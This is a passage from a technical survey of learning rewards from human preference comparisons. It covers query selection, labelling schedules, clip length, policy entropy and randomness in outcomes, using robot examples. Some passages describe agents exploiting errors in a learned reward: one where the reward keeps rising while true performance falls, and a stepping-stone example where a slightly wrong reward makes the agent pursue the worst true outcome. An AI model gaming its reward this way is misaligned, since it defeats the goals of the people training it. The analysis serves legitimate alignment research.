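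Almost all of this evidence comes from tasks where a program can check solutions, so a new correct solution gets its reward immediately. The experiments therefore show that a narrow policy misses good behaviour, but not that narrowing the policy leaves errors in a learned reward.

In a navigation task from *PB$^2$* (2025), the goal is in the top right corner, but an early reward model prefers the whole upper region. A single agent mostly visits areas where the predicted reward is high and leaves others poorly explored. Several agents cover more of the space only if they receive an explicit bonus for differing from one another. Without it, they converge on similar behaviour because the ensemble of reward models represents the remaining uncertainty poorly.

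That study varies the diversity of a group of agents, though, rather than the entropy of one policy. There seems to be no published experiment that changes only policy entropy and then measures the learned reward. Such an experiment would be easy to run in a simulator. A researcher could train with several entropy bonuses, hold the label budget and all other settings constant, and score each reward model on a fixed set of clips that includes galloping and scooting. Training a fresh agent on each frozen reward model would show whether the differences affect behaviour. For now, the case for preserving entropy in preference learning rests mainly on the mechanism and on evidence from related problems.

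### Returning to an earlier policy

If the policy has already collapsed, continuing from a saved checkpoint can take less time than waiting for it to recover. *Long-MDR* (Tai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a rule for this in the training of a model that answers questions about images by searching the web. Each attempt can involve up to 75 rounds of searches and other tool use, and collecting one batch of attempts took about 25 minutes in the later stages, so continuing to train a stuck policy would have wasted time.

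The rule compares moving averages of entropy and answer quality over a window of updates. It detects a collapse if, for several checks in a row, entropy has dropped by more than a set amount while answer quality has hardly changed. Training then returns to the last checkpoint before the collapse, restoring both the policy and the optimiser's internal state. The entropy coefficient rises to 0.005, and the learning rate falls from 0.000002 to 0.0000015.

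In Tai and colleagues' main experiment, training resumed from step 20. Entropy recovered, and by step 25 the model answered 42.3% of the validation questions correctly, more than the original continuation. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because they compare one resumed run with one original run and changed the learning rate as well as the bonus. The coefficient of 0.005 made entropy explode in He and colleagues' experiments, so it isn't a safe value to copy.

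Tai and colleagues prefer a late intervention to a permanent bonus because their policy explores enough at first, and extra randomness could disrupt useful behaviour it has just discovered. Early randomness is more valuable in preference learning because it also protects the labels at the beginning, when the reward model is least reliable. It therefore seems reasonable to use a modest bonus from the start and keep a rollback in reserve.

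The rule also needs to change for a learned reward. The reward in *Long-MDR* comes from a language model that compares each answer with a known correct one, so a plateau means performance has stalled. A learned reward can keep rising while the agent exploits a mistake in it, in which case the trigger would never fire. The trigger should instead depend on fresh human judgements or, in an experiment with a synthetic labeller, on the true reward.

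Restoring the policy also leaves the faulty reward model in place, so if training resumes immediately, the policy may collapse in the same way. It is safer to keep every label gathered so far, generate clips from the restored policy, and have a person compare them before the agent trains again. If 20% of the restored policy's clips show galloping, 50 random queries contain 16 mixed pairs on average. At $q=0.001$, getting 16 mixed pairs would take about 8,000 queries. Restoring the policy requires saved checkpoints, and imitation can save both the policy and the reward model at regular intervals through its `checkpoint_interval` setting.

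### Telling harmless convergence from collapse

A policy's entropy normally falls as the policy improves. The fall is a concern when the policy drops alternatives before the person has fairly compared them with the behavior it keeps. A policy that stopped galloping after the person preferred scooting in 30 of 35 mixed pairs has probably converged for a good reason, but if it stopped after a single mixed pair, its low entropy comes almost entirely from the reward model's predictions.

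Entropy alone can't distinguish these cases, so the log should also include some measure of behaviour. For the half-cheetah, the software can record body angle and forward speed in every clip and count how often a query includes both upright and upside-down movement.

| What to log | Harmless convergence | Likely collapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy entropy, on a logarithmic axis where it is positive | Falls after the main alternatives have appeared in many queries | Falls before then |
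| Mixed pairs so far, and who won them | Many, with a clear winner | Few or none |
| Spread of body angle and speed across clips | Narrows around behaviour that people like | Narrows around mediocre behaviour |
| True reward, or human comparisons with older checkpoints | Improves or stays high | Stalls at a low level |
| Entropy bonus or temperature, and the scale of the predicted reward | Their ratio changes little | The reward scale grows and swamps the bonus |

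For continuous torques, the standard deviation of each torque is easier to interpret than the entropy. The policy's confidence can't replace these measurements. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, training made the model more confident in both its correct and incorrect answers, and narrowed the gap in probability between them.

When the log is ambiguous, the operator can start a few episodes with the half-cheetah upright, or run an earlier checkpoint, and ask a person to compare perhaps 20 of the resulting clips with current ones. If people consistently prefer the current behaviour, the policy can safely leave those alternatives unexplored. If they prefer the older or upright movement, their labels give the reward model the comparisons it was missing.

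## Choosing which clips to compare

A million steps of half-cheetah behaviour contain about 33,000 separate 1.5-second clips, which make more than 500 million possible pairs. A person with time to label 700 pairs will see roughly one in 800,000, so the software's choice of pairs could matter a lot.

A selection rule can show the person a useful behaviour only if some of the candidate clips contain it. Christiano and colleagues drew ten candidate pairs for every pair they showed, so 700 queries would draw on 7,000 candidates. If 0.1% of clips show galloping, about 14 of those candidates pair a gallop with a scoot. Random choice would show the person 1.4 of them on average, and a perfect rule would show all 14.

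### Four rules and four pairs

The simplest rule is *uniform sampling*, which gives every pair in the pool the same chance of being chosen. It doesn't use the reward model, so the model's errors can't distort the selection.

The 2017 system uses *ensemble disagreement*. Each of its $M$ reward models predicts the probability $p_i$ that the person will prefer the first clip. The software shows the pairs for which these predictions vary most around their average $\bar p$:

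$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

*Predicted-label entropy* needs only one reward model. It applies the entropy formula to the person's answer, and is highest when the model predicts a coin flip:

$$-p\log p-(1-p)\log(1-p)$$

*Coverage sampling* ignores the predicted answers and spreads the queries over the behaviour in the pool. It treats each pair as a point $x$ that describes the states in both clips. A standard greedy method repeatedly adds the point that lies farthest from the set $C$ of pairs already chosen:

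$$\arg\max_x\ \min_{c\in C}\lVert x-c\rVert$$

Suppose the person has so far compared only scoots at 1 metre per second, and the pool holds the four pairs below. The distances use two numbers for each clip, its speed in metres per second and its posture, which is 1 if the robot is upright and 0 if it is on its back. The entropy comes from the first model's prediction.

| Pair | Three models' predictions that the first clip wins | Disagreement | Entropy | Distance from labelled pairs |
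| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: scoot at 1.1, scoot at 1.0 | 0.50, 0.51, 0.49 | 0.0001 | 0.69 | 0.1 |
| B: scoot at 2.0, scoot at 0.5 | 0.95, 0.96, 0.94 | 0.0001 | 0.20 | 1.1 |
| C: gallop at 2.0, scoot at 1.0 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 1.4 |
| D: standing upright, running backwards at 2.0 | 0.90, 0.93, 0.87 | 0.0006 | 0.33 | 3.5 |

Entropy selects A, a pair of nearly identical scoots whose label would add almost no information. Averaging the three predictions before computing entropy wouldn't fix this, because A and C would then tie at 0.50. Disagreement selects C, the most useful comparison for training the reward model. Coverage selects D, which shows new behaviour but has an obvious answer. Uniform sampling selects each pair a quarter of the time and is the only rule here that ever selects B.

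Disagreement looks best in this example because the three models happen to disagree about galloping. If they all gave the gallop a 10% chance, its score would be zero and the software would show D instead. Disagreement also scores each pair separately, so a batch of ten queries can contain ten versions of the same gallop against the same scoot. A hybrid rule is meant to prevent this by shortlisting uncertain pairs and then spreading the queries over the shortlist. With a shortlist of two, it would pick D from C and D.

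### Does disagreement beat random choice?

Christiano and colleagues tested their disagreement rule by replacing it with random choice and leaving the rest of the system unchanged. They used 700 synthetic labels and five runs for each robot task, and 5,500 labels and three runs for each Atari game. On some tasks, the disagreement rule performed worse than random choice. They show the results only as curves, so the size of the effect is hard to judge. They call the rule a crude approximation and would ideally have chosen queries by the expected value of the information in the answer.

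A year later, Ibarz and colleagues went back to uniform sampling. They report in one sentence, without figures, that ensemble disagreement was no better and slowed the reward model's updates.

B-Pref gives the best evidence for choosing clips by uncertainty. Lee and colleagues ran PEBBLE ten times with each selection rule on a simulated four-legged robot. Disagreement and entropy beat uniform sampling, but coverage did not and took longer to compute. In a test with 2,000 queries and a labeller that could declare ties, the two uncertainty rules produced more ties than the others but still led to higher returns. A tie is useful if the reward models disagreed about which clip was better, because it brings their predictions closer together.

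Adikari and colleagues found a smaller benefit in LEMUR. They trained a half-cheetah on labels from two synthetic labellers, one favouring speed and the other low effort. Choosing the highest-entropy pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed was slightly but consistently better than uniform sampling over five seeds.

The pool from which clips are drawn may explain part of the conflict. Christiano et al. and Ibarz et al. took clips from the agent's latest trajectories, so even a random pair showed its current behaviour. PEBBLE draws from stored experience, where a random pair is more likely to show behaviour the agent has given up. Such a pool contains more bad queries for an uncertainty rule to filter out. None of these studies tests this explanation directly, but it suggests that the choice of pool deserves at least as much attention as the choice of rule.

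### Clips from the current policy

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* that existing rules for choosing clips waste labels on behaviour the agent has abandoned. They first show this in a toy task with eight labels in total, where an agent crosses a square from one corner area to another. Uniform sampling and disagreement-based sampling often picked clips from places the current policy no longer visited. The agent learned faster when the labels went to recent clips.

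Their method, QPA, changes PEBBLE as follows:

1. The software keeps the latest trajectories in a separate pool, 10 of them for most tasks and 30 or 60 for robot arms.
2. It draws pairs uniformly from that pool for the person to compare.
3. It cuts each labelled pair into 20 pairs of shorter, overlapping clips with the same label, and fits a single reward model to them.
4. The agent takes half of its training data from the recent pool and half from all stored experience.

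The table shows average final scores over five runs with a synthetic labeller. PEBBLE chose its queries by disagreement.

| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | QPA | Trained on the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two-legged robot, walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Robot arm, opening a drawer | 3,000 | 58% | 65% | 92% |

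The gain for the two-legged robot is large. The results in the last two rows are much less certain, because the standard deviation between runs was about 300 points for the four-legged robot and over 40 percentage points for the drawer.

These scores are for the complete method, but Hu and colleagues also added only the recent pool to PEBBLE. This clearly improved learning on the three tasks they tried, two with the two-legged robot and one with the cheetah. Their settings for PEBBLE list a query pool of 100 trajectories, so the change is from roughly the last 100 episodes to the last 10. Performance fell when they took 20% or 50% of QPA's queries from the full replay memory. A pool of 50 trajectories gave no advantage on one running task, and a pool of 5 sometimes gave none either, perhaps because its clips were too similar.

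A short proof supports the idea. Suppose the predicted reward is off by at most $\epsilon$ on average over the states and actions the current policy produces, and the agent's value estimates add an error of at most $\alpha$. Then the estimated long-run value of the policy's actions is off by at most

$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\alpha$$

on average. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, reward errors count a hundredfold, so it pays to make them small where the agent spends its time.

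But the bound covers only behaviour the current policy already produces, so QPA relies on the agent's own exploration to add new behaviour to the pool. Hu and colleagues saw this reliance when performance dropped after they removed the entropy bonus from soft actor-critic.

The cheetah is at risk of settling on a bad gait. Its synthetic labeller compares clips only by forward speed, so it ranked a robot sliding forward while lying down above one standing still. Agents trained on these labels sometimes rolled over, while those trained on human labels moved more naturally.

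The 2017 algorithms take their clips from the current policy, so they already get most of QPA's benefit. QPA's advice matters for methods that store a long history, such as PEBBLE.

### Queries that could change the best policy

From its recorded behaviour, *OPRIDE* selects the queries most likely to change which policy looks best. Each round has four steps:

1. Fit several reward models to the labels so far.
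2. For each reward model, train a *value function* $V_i$, which estimates long-run reward.
3. Find the pair of trajectories $\tau_1,\tau_2$ on which two value functions disagree most about the difference in value.
4. Ask for the label and start again.

The score in the third step is

$$\big|(V_i(\tau_1)-V_j(\tau_1))-(V_i(\tau_2)-V_j(\tau_2))\big|$$

Suppose one value function gives a gallop 10 and a scoot 6, and another gives them 3 and 7. The score is $|7-(-1)|=8$, and because the two functions prefer different clips, the label will count against one of them. If the second function instead gave every trajectory 5 less than the first, the score would be zero, which is sensible because no comparison could reveal a constant offset. Two bad falls with values between 0 and 1 can score at most 2, so the rule tends not to select pairs of falls on which the functions disagree only slightly.

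The accompanying theory also restricts the search to policies that are best under at least one reward consistent with the labels. The practical version omits this restriction and relies on the value functions to direct the search towards promising behaviour.

With ten labels per task and five seeds, *OPRIDE* averaged 65.3 on ten Meta-World tasks. An earlier method that also selects queries to learn about the best policy averaged 57.0, and one that uses ensemble disagreement averaged 30.4. These methods differ in more than their queries, so an ablation on seven tasks is a better test of query selection. All its variants trained the final policy with the same rule, which discounts future reward more heavily where the value estimates disagree. Random queries averaged 58.1, queries chosen by disagreement 56.8, and the full method 83.5. Disagreement was therefore no better than random selection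 here, though an ensemble trained on fewer than ten labels is unreliable.

About two-thirds of the gain over random queries came from two tasks. Scores rose from 13.8 to 79.0 for inserting a peg and from 28.7 to 78.5 for sweeping. They barely changed for pressing a button, from 77.2 to 77.7.

Recorded data can also make a learned reward look better than it is, because an agent that stays close to good recordings does well whatever the reward. The paper tests this by setting every reward to zero. On a pushing task, agents scored 57.5 with zero reward and 59.1 with *OPRIDE*, so the labels added almost nothing. On sweeping, agents with zero reward scored 29.0, about the same as with ten random queries, so *OPRIDE*'s 78.5 is convincing evidence that the choice of queries mattered.

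It is unclear how well this would work for an agent that is still exploring. Retraining several value functions after every label is practical for ten labels but takes a lot of compute for 700. A value function trained on recordings that contain no galloping also cannot reliably estimate the value of a gallop.

### Comparing policies trained from scratch

Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, attribute the lack of variety to how policies are usually trained. Each new policy is a small update of the last one, so its behaviour stays similar even after the reward model has changed. They call this *policy bias*. Their remedy is to train a new policy from scratch after every reward update.

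Each round begins with a randomly initialised policy. It trains on a weighted sum of two rewards:

$$r=(1-\beta)R^H+\beta R^D$$

$R^H$ is the usual reward learned from preferences. $R^D$ comes from a second network, the *discriminator*, which predicts whether a person could say which of two policies is better. With $\beta=0.6$, more than half the weight goes to $R^D$, which rewards behavior that people can rank against earlier policies.

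The software then pairs the finished policy with stored ones. Ten times per round, it runs both policies in a pair and asks the person which one they prefer. Clear answers train the reward model, while the discriminator learns from both clear and undecided answers. The next round starts with another new policy.

The discriminator is also supposed to help choose the opponent. DAPPER picks an earlier policy $x$ with probability proportional to $e^{\alpha D_x}$, where $D_x$ is the predicted chance that a person can rank it against the new policy. But Kadokawa and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.001. Since $D_x$ lies between 0 and 1, the most favoured opponent is at most 0.1% more likely to be picked than the least favoured, so sampling is practically uniform. The gains must come almost entirely from the way DAPPER produces behaviour.

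Five participants watched the same 105 pairs of videos of a four-legged robot in a test of how well people can rank policies. For each pair, they had to say which robot's body height and tilt were closer to those in a reference video. When the two were about equally close, participants couldn't decide in roughly 60% of cases. When the difference was above 0.4 on the paper's scale, they could always decide. The main experiments used a synthetic labeller that marks a pair as undecidable when the difference is below a threshold of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4.

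DAPPER needed about a tenth as many queries as earlier methods to reach the target posture. At the 0.4 threshold, methods that compare clips from a single policy did not reach the posture within 2,000 queries. Removing $R^D$ more than tripled the number of queries DAPPER needed. DAPPER beat the single-policy baseline even when the labeller could rank every pair, which supports the claim that small policy updates limit variety.

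Each round took only 13 to 14 minutes, most of which went to retraining the policy in 128 parallel simulations. The baseline kept its policy between rounds, so its rounds could be much shorter, but it needed so many more of them that its best setting took about twice as long overall. Retraining every round would be impractical on a task where one policy takes a day to train.

The experiments were also a fairly easy test. Hand-written constraints already made the robot walk at the right speed without collisions, so it had to learn only its walking style from the labels. The reward model received at most six hand-chosen features, such as body height and foot timing. Kadokawa and colleagues acknowledge that people care about aspects of movement that these features don't capture.

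DAPPER discards undecided answers when fitting the reward, whereas B-Pref trains on ties. This helps explain why B-Pref could benefit from queries that often ended in ties, while DAPPER is designed to avoid such queries. An operator who wants to use an uncertainty rule should therefore make sure that the interface distinguishes "equally good" from "can't tell" and that ties are used to train the reward model.

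### Choosing a pool

The label budget may affect how wide a range of behaviour the clips should cover. Hu and colleagues had 100 labels for the cheetah, and spreading them over old behaviour would have left few for improving the current gait. Adikari and colleagues did almost the opposite, drawing their pairs from the exploratory behaviour the agent had collected before the first label. Their agents still came close to ones trained on the true rewards, but their default budget was 3,900 labels from each labeller. The difference in budgets is a plausible explanation for the different choices, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

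Recent clips seem a good default when the query budget is small and the agent's behaviour is still changing. This no longer holds once the recent clips all look alike, because if all ten episodes in the pool show scooting, no query can include galloping. The operator could then pair current clips with clips from an early checkpoint or a separately trained policy. Every query would still include the agent's current behaviour, as in DAPPER, but the person could compare it with something different. If no stored policy gallops either, the agent needs better exploration.

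This advice is for improving the agent. A reward model fitted mostly to recent clips may rank other behaviour badly, which matters if someone wants to reuse the reward.

### When to ask

Labels from the untrained policy give the reward model a start, but behaviour the agent learns later needs labels too. On the robot tasks, Christiano and colleagues collected the first quarter of the labels before training. After $T$ frames, the labelling rate was proportional to

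$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{T+2{,}000{,}000}$$

Under this schedule, the first 2 million frames, the next 4 million, and the following 8 million each get the same number of labels. On Atari, the rate fell more slowly, halving after 5 million frames.

The Atari reward model was trained on only the latest 3,000 labels, to give new behaviour enough weight. Once 3,500 labels had been collected, training no longer included the 500 from the untrained policy. After that, nothing prevented the model's predictions for early behaviour from drifting.

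The exact labelling schedule seems to matter little as long as labelling continues. Lee and colleagues gave PEBBLE the same total number of labels at a constant, falling or rising rate, with ten runs each and an error-free labeller. The falling schedule started with twice as many queries as the constant one, and the rising schedule with half as many. Neither did much better than the constant schedule on most tasks. PEBBLE explores before its first query, though, so this result may not hold for an agent whose first clips show only twitching.

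Long gaps between labels are riskier. In the 2017 experiments, progress on the Hopper was irregular because one contractor didn't follow the usual labelling schedule. Christiano and colleagues also suspect that uneven labelling concentrated some of the human Atari labels in narrow parts of the games. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, the four-legged robot learned quickly at first but stopped improving after the last label. Saving some labels for late in training is an easy precaution, and pausing the agent when the person takes a break prevents it from training for hours on an outdated reward.

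### How long a clip should be

A longer clip shows more behaviour, but the person still gives only one answer per comparison. Suppose one half-cheetah earns 0.05 more reward than another at every step. The Fisher information then measures how precisely one label lets us estimate that advantage, relative to its true size.

| Clip length | Total difference in reward | Information per label | Information per 100 steps of clip |
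| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 step (0.05 seconds) | 0.05 | 0.0006 | 0.06 |
| 15 steps (0.75 seconds) | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| 30 steps (1.5 seconds) | 1.5 | 0.34 | 1.12 |
| 60 steps (3 seconds) | 3 | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| 120 steps (6 seconds) | 6 | 0.09 | 0.07 |

Comparing single steps is nearly useless because the person's choice is almost random. At six seconds, the person picks the better clip so reliably that the label gives little information about how much better it is. Between these extremes, doubling the length from 30 to 60 steps slightly raises the information per label but lowers it per step. Real differences between clips vary more over time than this assumes. A robot may gallop, stumble and recover within six seconds, and one label doesn't identify which part the person liked.

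Christiano and colleagues found the same trade-off in practice, with longer clips helping more per clip but less per frame. On the robot tasks, single frames did much worse than clips for the same number of labels. They chose clips of 1.5 seconds for the robots and about 1.7 seconds for Atari.

Adikari and colleagues compared clips of 1, 35 and 50 steps on the half-cheetah, with 300 queries per labeller. The shorter clips gave faster progress at first, but performance levelled off by about 200,000 steps. Performance with 50-step clips then moved ahead and kept improving. They conclude that the amount of behaviour in each query matters much more than which clips the software selects. The comparison somewhat favours long clips, since 300 queries show 30,000 steps of behaviour with 50-step clips and only 600 with single steps, and a synthetic labeller takes no longer to judge a long clip.

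Clip length matters when a person does the labelling, because watching takes time. Christiano and colleagues noticed that people needed a while just to understand what was happening in a very short clip, so shortening it further saved almost no time. For longer clips, answering time grew roughly in proportion to length, and they aimed for the shortest clip in this range. An operator can find that length for a new task by timing a few dozen answers at several lengths before the real labelling starts.

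## How chance in the environment and the policy changes the comparisons

Two clips can differ because the agent behaved differently or because it was luckier in one of them. The person comparing them sees only the result, and the reward model learns from the label either way. Some kinds of randomness help the reward model, some add almost nothing, and some lead it to learn the wrong reward.

### Where the variety in clips comes from

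If the half-cheetah always starts in the same pose, the physics has no randomness, and the policy always outputs the same torques in the same state, every episode is identical. The 1,000 steps of an episode contain 33 non-overlapping 1.5-second clips, which make 528 pairs, and running more episodes adds no new pairs until training changes the policy. If the half-cheetah has a steady gait, most of those pairs show the same stride twice.

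Variety has to come from somewhere, and there are four places to get it.

| Source | Example | What differs between clips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting states | Some episodes start upright, others on the back | The situations the policy has to handle |
| Random transitions | A gust of wind or a slippery patch | The result of the same action |
| Independent noise in each action | Each torque is slightly off, in a new direction at every step | Small details of the movement |
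| Lasting differences between policies or episodes | One episode gallops and another scoots | The behaviour throughout the clip |

In the standard half-cheetah task, trajectories vary because of small changes in the starting pose and noise in the policy. The simulator's transitions are deterministic.

Independent noise at each step adds little useful variety because it mostly cancels over a clip. Suppose it pushes a feature, such as forward speed, up or down by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 at every step. Over a 25-step clip, the feature's total then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{25}=5$. If one episode is instead faster by 1 at every step, its total is higher by 25. When reward gaps are small, the information in a label grows with the square of the feature difference, so one comparison of clips with a lasting difference gives about as much information as 25 comparisons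 of clips that differ only by noise. The gap widens with longer clips. At 100 steps, the noise has a standard deviation of 10, while the lasting difference adds up to 100.

Noise that persists for several steps has an effect between those of independent noise and constant noise. If each push lasts five steps and has a standard deviation of 1, the total over 25 steps has a standard deviation of about 11. This is one reason to lengthen the random stretches that imitation's `exploration_frac` setting produces. Independent noise can also matter more on an unstable robot, where one bad torque may make the robot fall and stay down for the rest of the clip.

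Two policies that behave consistently aren't enough to measure the weights on speed and posture separately, because every comparison between them has the same feature difference. With $k$ such policies, the feature differences span at most $k-1$ dimensions, so measuring ten weights takes at least eleven policies or some other source of variation.

### Constant entropy, shrinking variety

In some systems, policy entropy can't reveal a loss of variety at all. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Policy Entropy Constraint Fails*, studied flow-based image models, which turn random noise into a picture over a series of steps. At each step the model predicts a mean, and the software adds Gaussian noise of a size that a schedule fixes in advance. The entropy of one step is

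$$\mathcal H_t=\frac d2\log\!\left(2\pi e\,\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of values in the image representation and $\sigma_t^2\,\Delta t$ is the variance of the added noise. Training changes only the mean, which doesn't appear in the formula, so the entropy stays the same whatever the model learns.

Images became less varied when Tan and colleagues trained the image model FLUX.dev on PickScore, a reward model of people's taste in images. They generated 100 images for each of 85 prompts. The Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct items a set contains, fell from 5.14 before training to 2.82 after, while average PickScore rose from 0.226 to 0.243. Each update shifts probability toward the best-scoring images in the latest batch. Over many updates, the means therefore converge on one kind of image, and the fixed noise varies only its details.

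An entropy bonus computed in the model's own image representation left the Vendi score at 2.74. A bonus for spread in the features of a network that judges images raised it to 6.41, above the untrained model's score. Quality was still better than before training on all six measures, but worse on most of them than without the bonus.

A robot policy that adds torque noise of fixed size also has the same entropy whether it has learned to gallop or to scoot, so entropy can't distinguish the two. The image experiments used a reward model that was already trained, so they don't show how the lost variety would affect a reward that is still being learned.

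### When luck decides the label

Random transitions cause a different problem. Suppose a risky action gives a reward of +100 with probability 0.1 and −1 otherwise, and a safe action gives 0. The risky action's average reward is $0.1\times100-0.9\times1=9.1$. A Bradley-Terry labeller compares one outcome of the risky action with the safe action, and the reward model receives only the action as input.

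When the gamble pays off, the labeller practically always prefers it. When it fails, the labeller prefers it 27% of the time, because a gap of 1 is small enough for frequent mistakes. The risky action therefore wins

$$0.1\times1+0.9\times0.27\approx0.34$$

of the comparisons. The reward model has one number for the risky action, and the best fit puts it $\log(0.34/0.66)\approx-0.65$ relative to the safe action. The true figure is +9.1, so the agent learns to avoid the better action. More labels only make the model more certain of −0.65, and an ensemble doesn't help either, since all its members converge on the same number.

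A more accurate labeller makes the error worse. One that never makes mistakes prefers the risky action exactly 10% of the time, which gives a fitted gap of about −2.2. This happens because the Bradley-Terry curve flattens, so a jackpot of 100 counts for barely more than a jackpot of 5 when both win nearly every comparison. If all the payoffs were a thousand times smaller, the curve would be almost straight over their range and the fitted gap would be the correct value, 0.0091.

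Reversing the signs makes the case more dangerous. If an action gives a reward of +1 with probability 0.9 and −100 otherwise, its average reward is −9.1, but it wins 66% of the comparisons. A half-cheetah could learn a gait this way that is slightly faster in most clips but occasionally ends in a crash.

A reward model that receives the outcome as input can learn separate rewards for the winning and losing states instead of one number that covers both. The agent then experiences both outcomes during training, and reinforcement learning averages their rewards according to how often each occurs.

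This removes the bias, but the size of the jackpot still has to be estimated. The loss is easy to estimate, since the labeller prefers it to the safe action in 27% of comparisons, which implies a gap of −1. The gamble is worth taking only if the fitted reward for the jackpot exceeds 9, and at a gap of 9 the labeller would prefer the safe action only about once in 8,100 comparisons. A few hundred labels are too few to distinguish a jackpot of 9 from one of 100, or even from one of 7. Comparing the jackpot with outcomes of intermediate value would help, because a chain of small gaps can be measured much more accurately than a single large gap.

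### Judging the result or the decision

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose another way out, which is to base the label on the quality of the decisions in a clip. They define the *regret* of a clip as

$$\sum_t\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the expected future reward of the best policy from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ is the same quantity if the agent takes action $a$ first. This regret is defined for a single clip, unlike the regret that theorists use to measure exploration. It is zero if every action was the best available, even if one of those actions was a gamble that failed.

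Their proof uses a choice between a safe action that gives a reward of 0 and a risky one that gives either −10 or a positive reward, with equal probability. The agent should take the risky action if the positive reward is 11, but not if it is 9. Perfect labels based on summed reward show only the order of the outcomes, which is the same in both cases. Regret labels show which action is better because, whatever the risky action's outcome, they favour that action when the positive reward is 11 and the safe one when it is 9.

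Knox and colleagues tested this in small grids. A safe exit gave a reward of 50, each step gave −1, and one or more risky exits gave a high or a low reward with equal probability. For each grid, they generated 3,000 pairs of three-step clips, labelled them by summed reward or by regret, and fitted a reward with the matching preference model. The table gives the number of grids, out of ten, in which the best policy for the learned reward was near-optimal.

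| Risky exit pays | Average | Summed reward, perfect labels | Summed reward, noisy labels | Regret, perfect or noisy labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1 or −50 | −24.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| +100 or −1 | 49.5 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| +1,000 or −50 | 475 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| +100 or −1,000 | −450 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The top two rows are easy. With payoffs of +1 and −50, both outcomes are worse than the safe exit, so the order of the outcomes is enough to decide. With +100 and −1, the gamble is worth almost the same as the safe exit, so a wrong choice loses little reward. Only the bottom two rows require the labels to show how large the payoffs are. In those rows, labels based on summed reward failed in three of the four conditions.

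The learned reward took the next state as an input, so these failures do not come from the action-only bias of the earlier example. They are consistent with the problem of measuring a large jackpot. Noise fixed the case with a possible loss of 1,000, but probably not by revealing the payoffs directly, because the winning exit is worth 50 more than the safe one and a noisy labeller almost never makes a mistake at that gap. The paper does not explain why the two rows differ.

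The synthetic labeller computed regret labels from the true reward and the best policy, so the labels took into account whether a gamble was worth taking. A person who can't work that out may give labels that reflect a mistaken view of the odds.

### What people actually judge

People seem to look beyond the rewards within a clip. Knox and colleagues collected 1,812 labels from 50 people who watched a delivery van move around a grid without random transitions. The regret model predicted their choices better than summed reward did, with an average loss of 0.57 compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. Even among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the van that ended up in a better position.

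Without randomness, though, good decisions and good prospects are the same thing. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, separated them by adding tunnels that sent the van to a random other tunnel. They asked groups of ten people one of three questions:

- "Which path do you prefer?"
- "Which path reflects better decision-making?"
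- "Which path do you prefer to start with?"

The question about decisions was meant to bring labels closer to the regret model. The question about starting was meant to make people count the reward in the clip plus any improvement in the van's prospects, including improvement due to luck. Both shifted labels slightly in the intended direction, but neither shift was statistically significant. The question about starting also had a significant unintended effect, moving labels toward the regret model. Ten people per group is too few to choose a wording, but these results are a reason to pilot the question before collecting thousands of labels.

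Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest deliberately collecting labels on both results and decisions. For example, a person can label winning a lottery as better than losing it and still label buying the ticket as a mistake.

### Goals mixed with beliefs

A clip usually ends before the episode does, so the person comparing clips has to guess what happens next. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, illustrate this with a robot that should reach a treasure quickly. In clip A it moves left and receives a penalty of 1, and in clip B it takes another route and receives a penalty of 2. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end prefers B. Someone else might prefer A because they think the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot back on the right, near the treasure. Both people have the same goal, and their preferences differ only because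 they believe different things about the environment.

Suppose the person picks A because they wrongly believe that the grid wraps around. An agent that knows the layout and assumes the person does too will explain this choice by inferring a large reward at the left edge. This happens under the regret model, which assumes that the person's beliefs are correct.

Marklund and Van Roy instead score a clip by its *bootstrapped return*,

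$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)$$

where $V(s_T)$ is the person's own estimate, right or wrong, of the reward still to come. The algorithm learns $r$ and $V$ together, uses $r$ to train the agent, and discards $V$. A mistaken belief about the grid then ends up in $V$, and so would an inflated view of a gamble's odds when the clip stops before the gamble pays off.

This separation provably works under two assumptions. First, a reward function must describe the person's preferences over endless runs. Second, the person must compare clips by imagining that every run continues according to one consistent rule, under which the starting point stops mattering in the long run. Any pair $(r,V)$ that reproduces all of the person's choices then contains an $r$ that expresses the person's goals. The method still recovers the right $r$ if the person counts only the reward within the clip. Real labellers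 may not use one consistent rule, because they learn how the robot behaves as they watch it.

The standard method has no $V$, so the person's expectations go into the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small amount of this can make the policy perform very badly. Its example has a waiting state with reward 0, a stepping stone with reward $-1$ per step, and a goal with reward $M$, from which the agent returns to the waiting state. The agent can stay on the stepping stone indefinitely, but it has only a small probability of leaving the waiting state at each step.

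With $M=100$ and a probability of 1%, the best policy keeps heading for the goal and earns about 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the stepping stone 5, because people liked seeing the agent on its way to the goal. Standing on the stepping stone then earns 5 per step in predicted reward, while heading for the goal earns about 1.03. The agent therefore stays on the stepping stone, where its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible.

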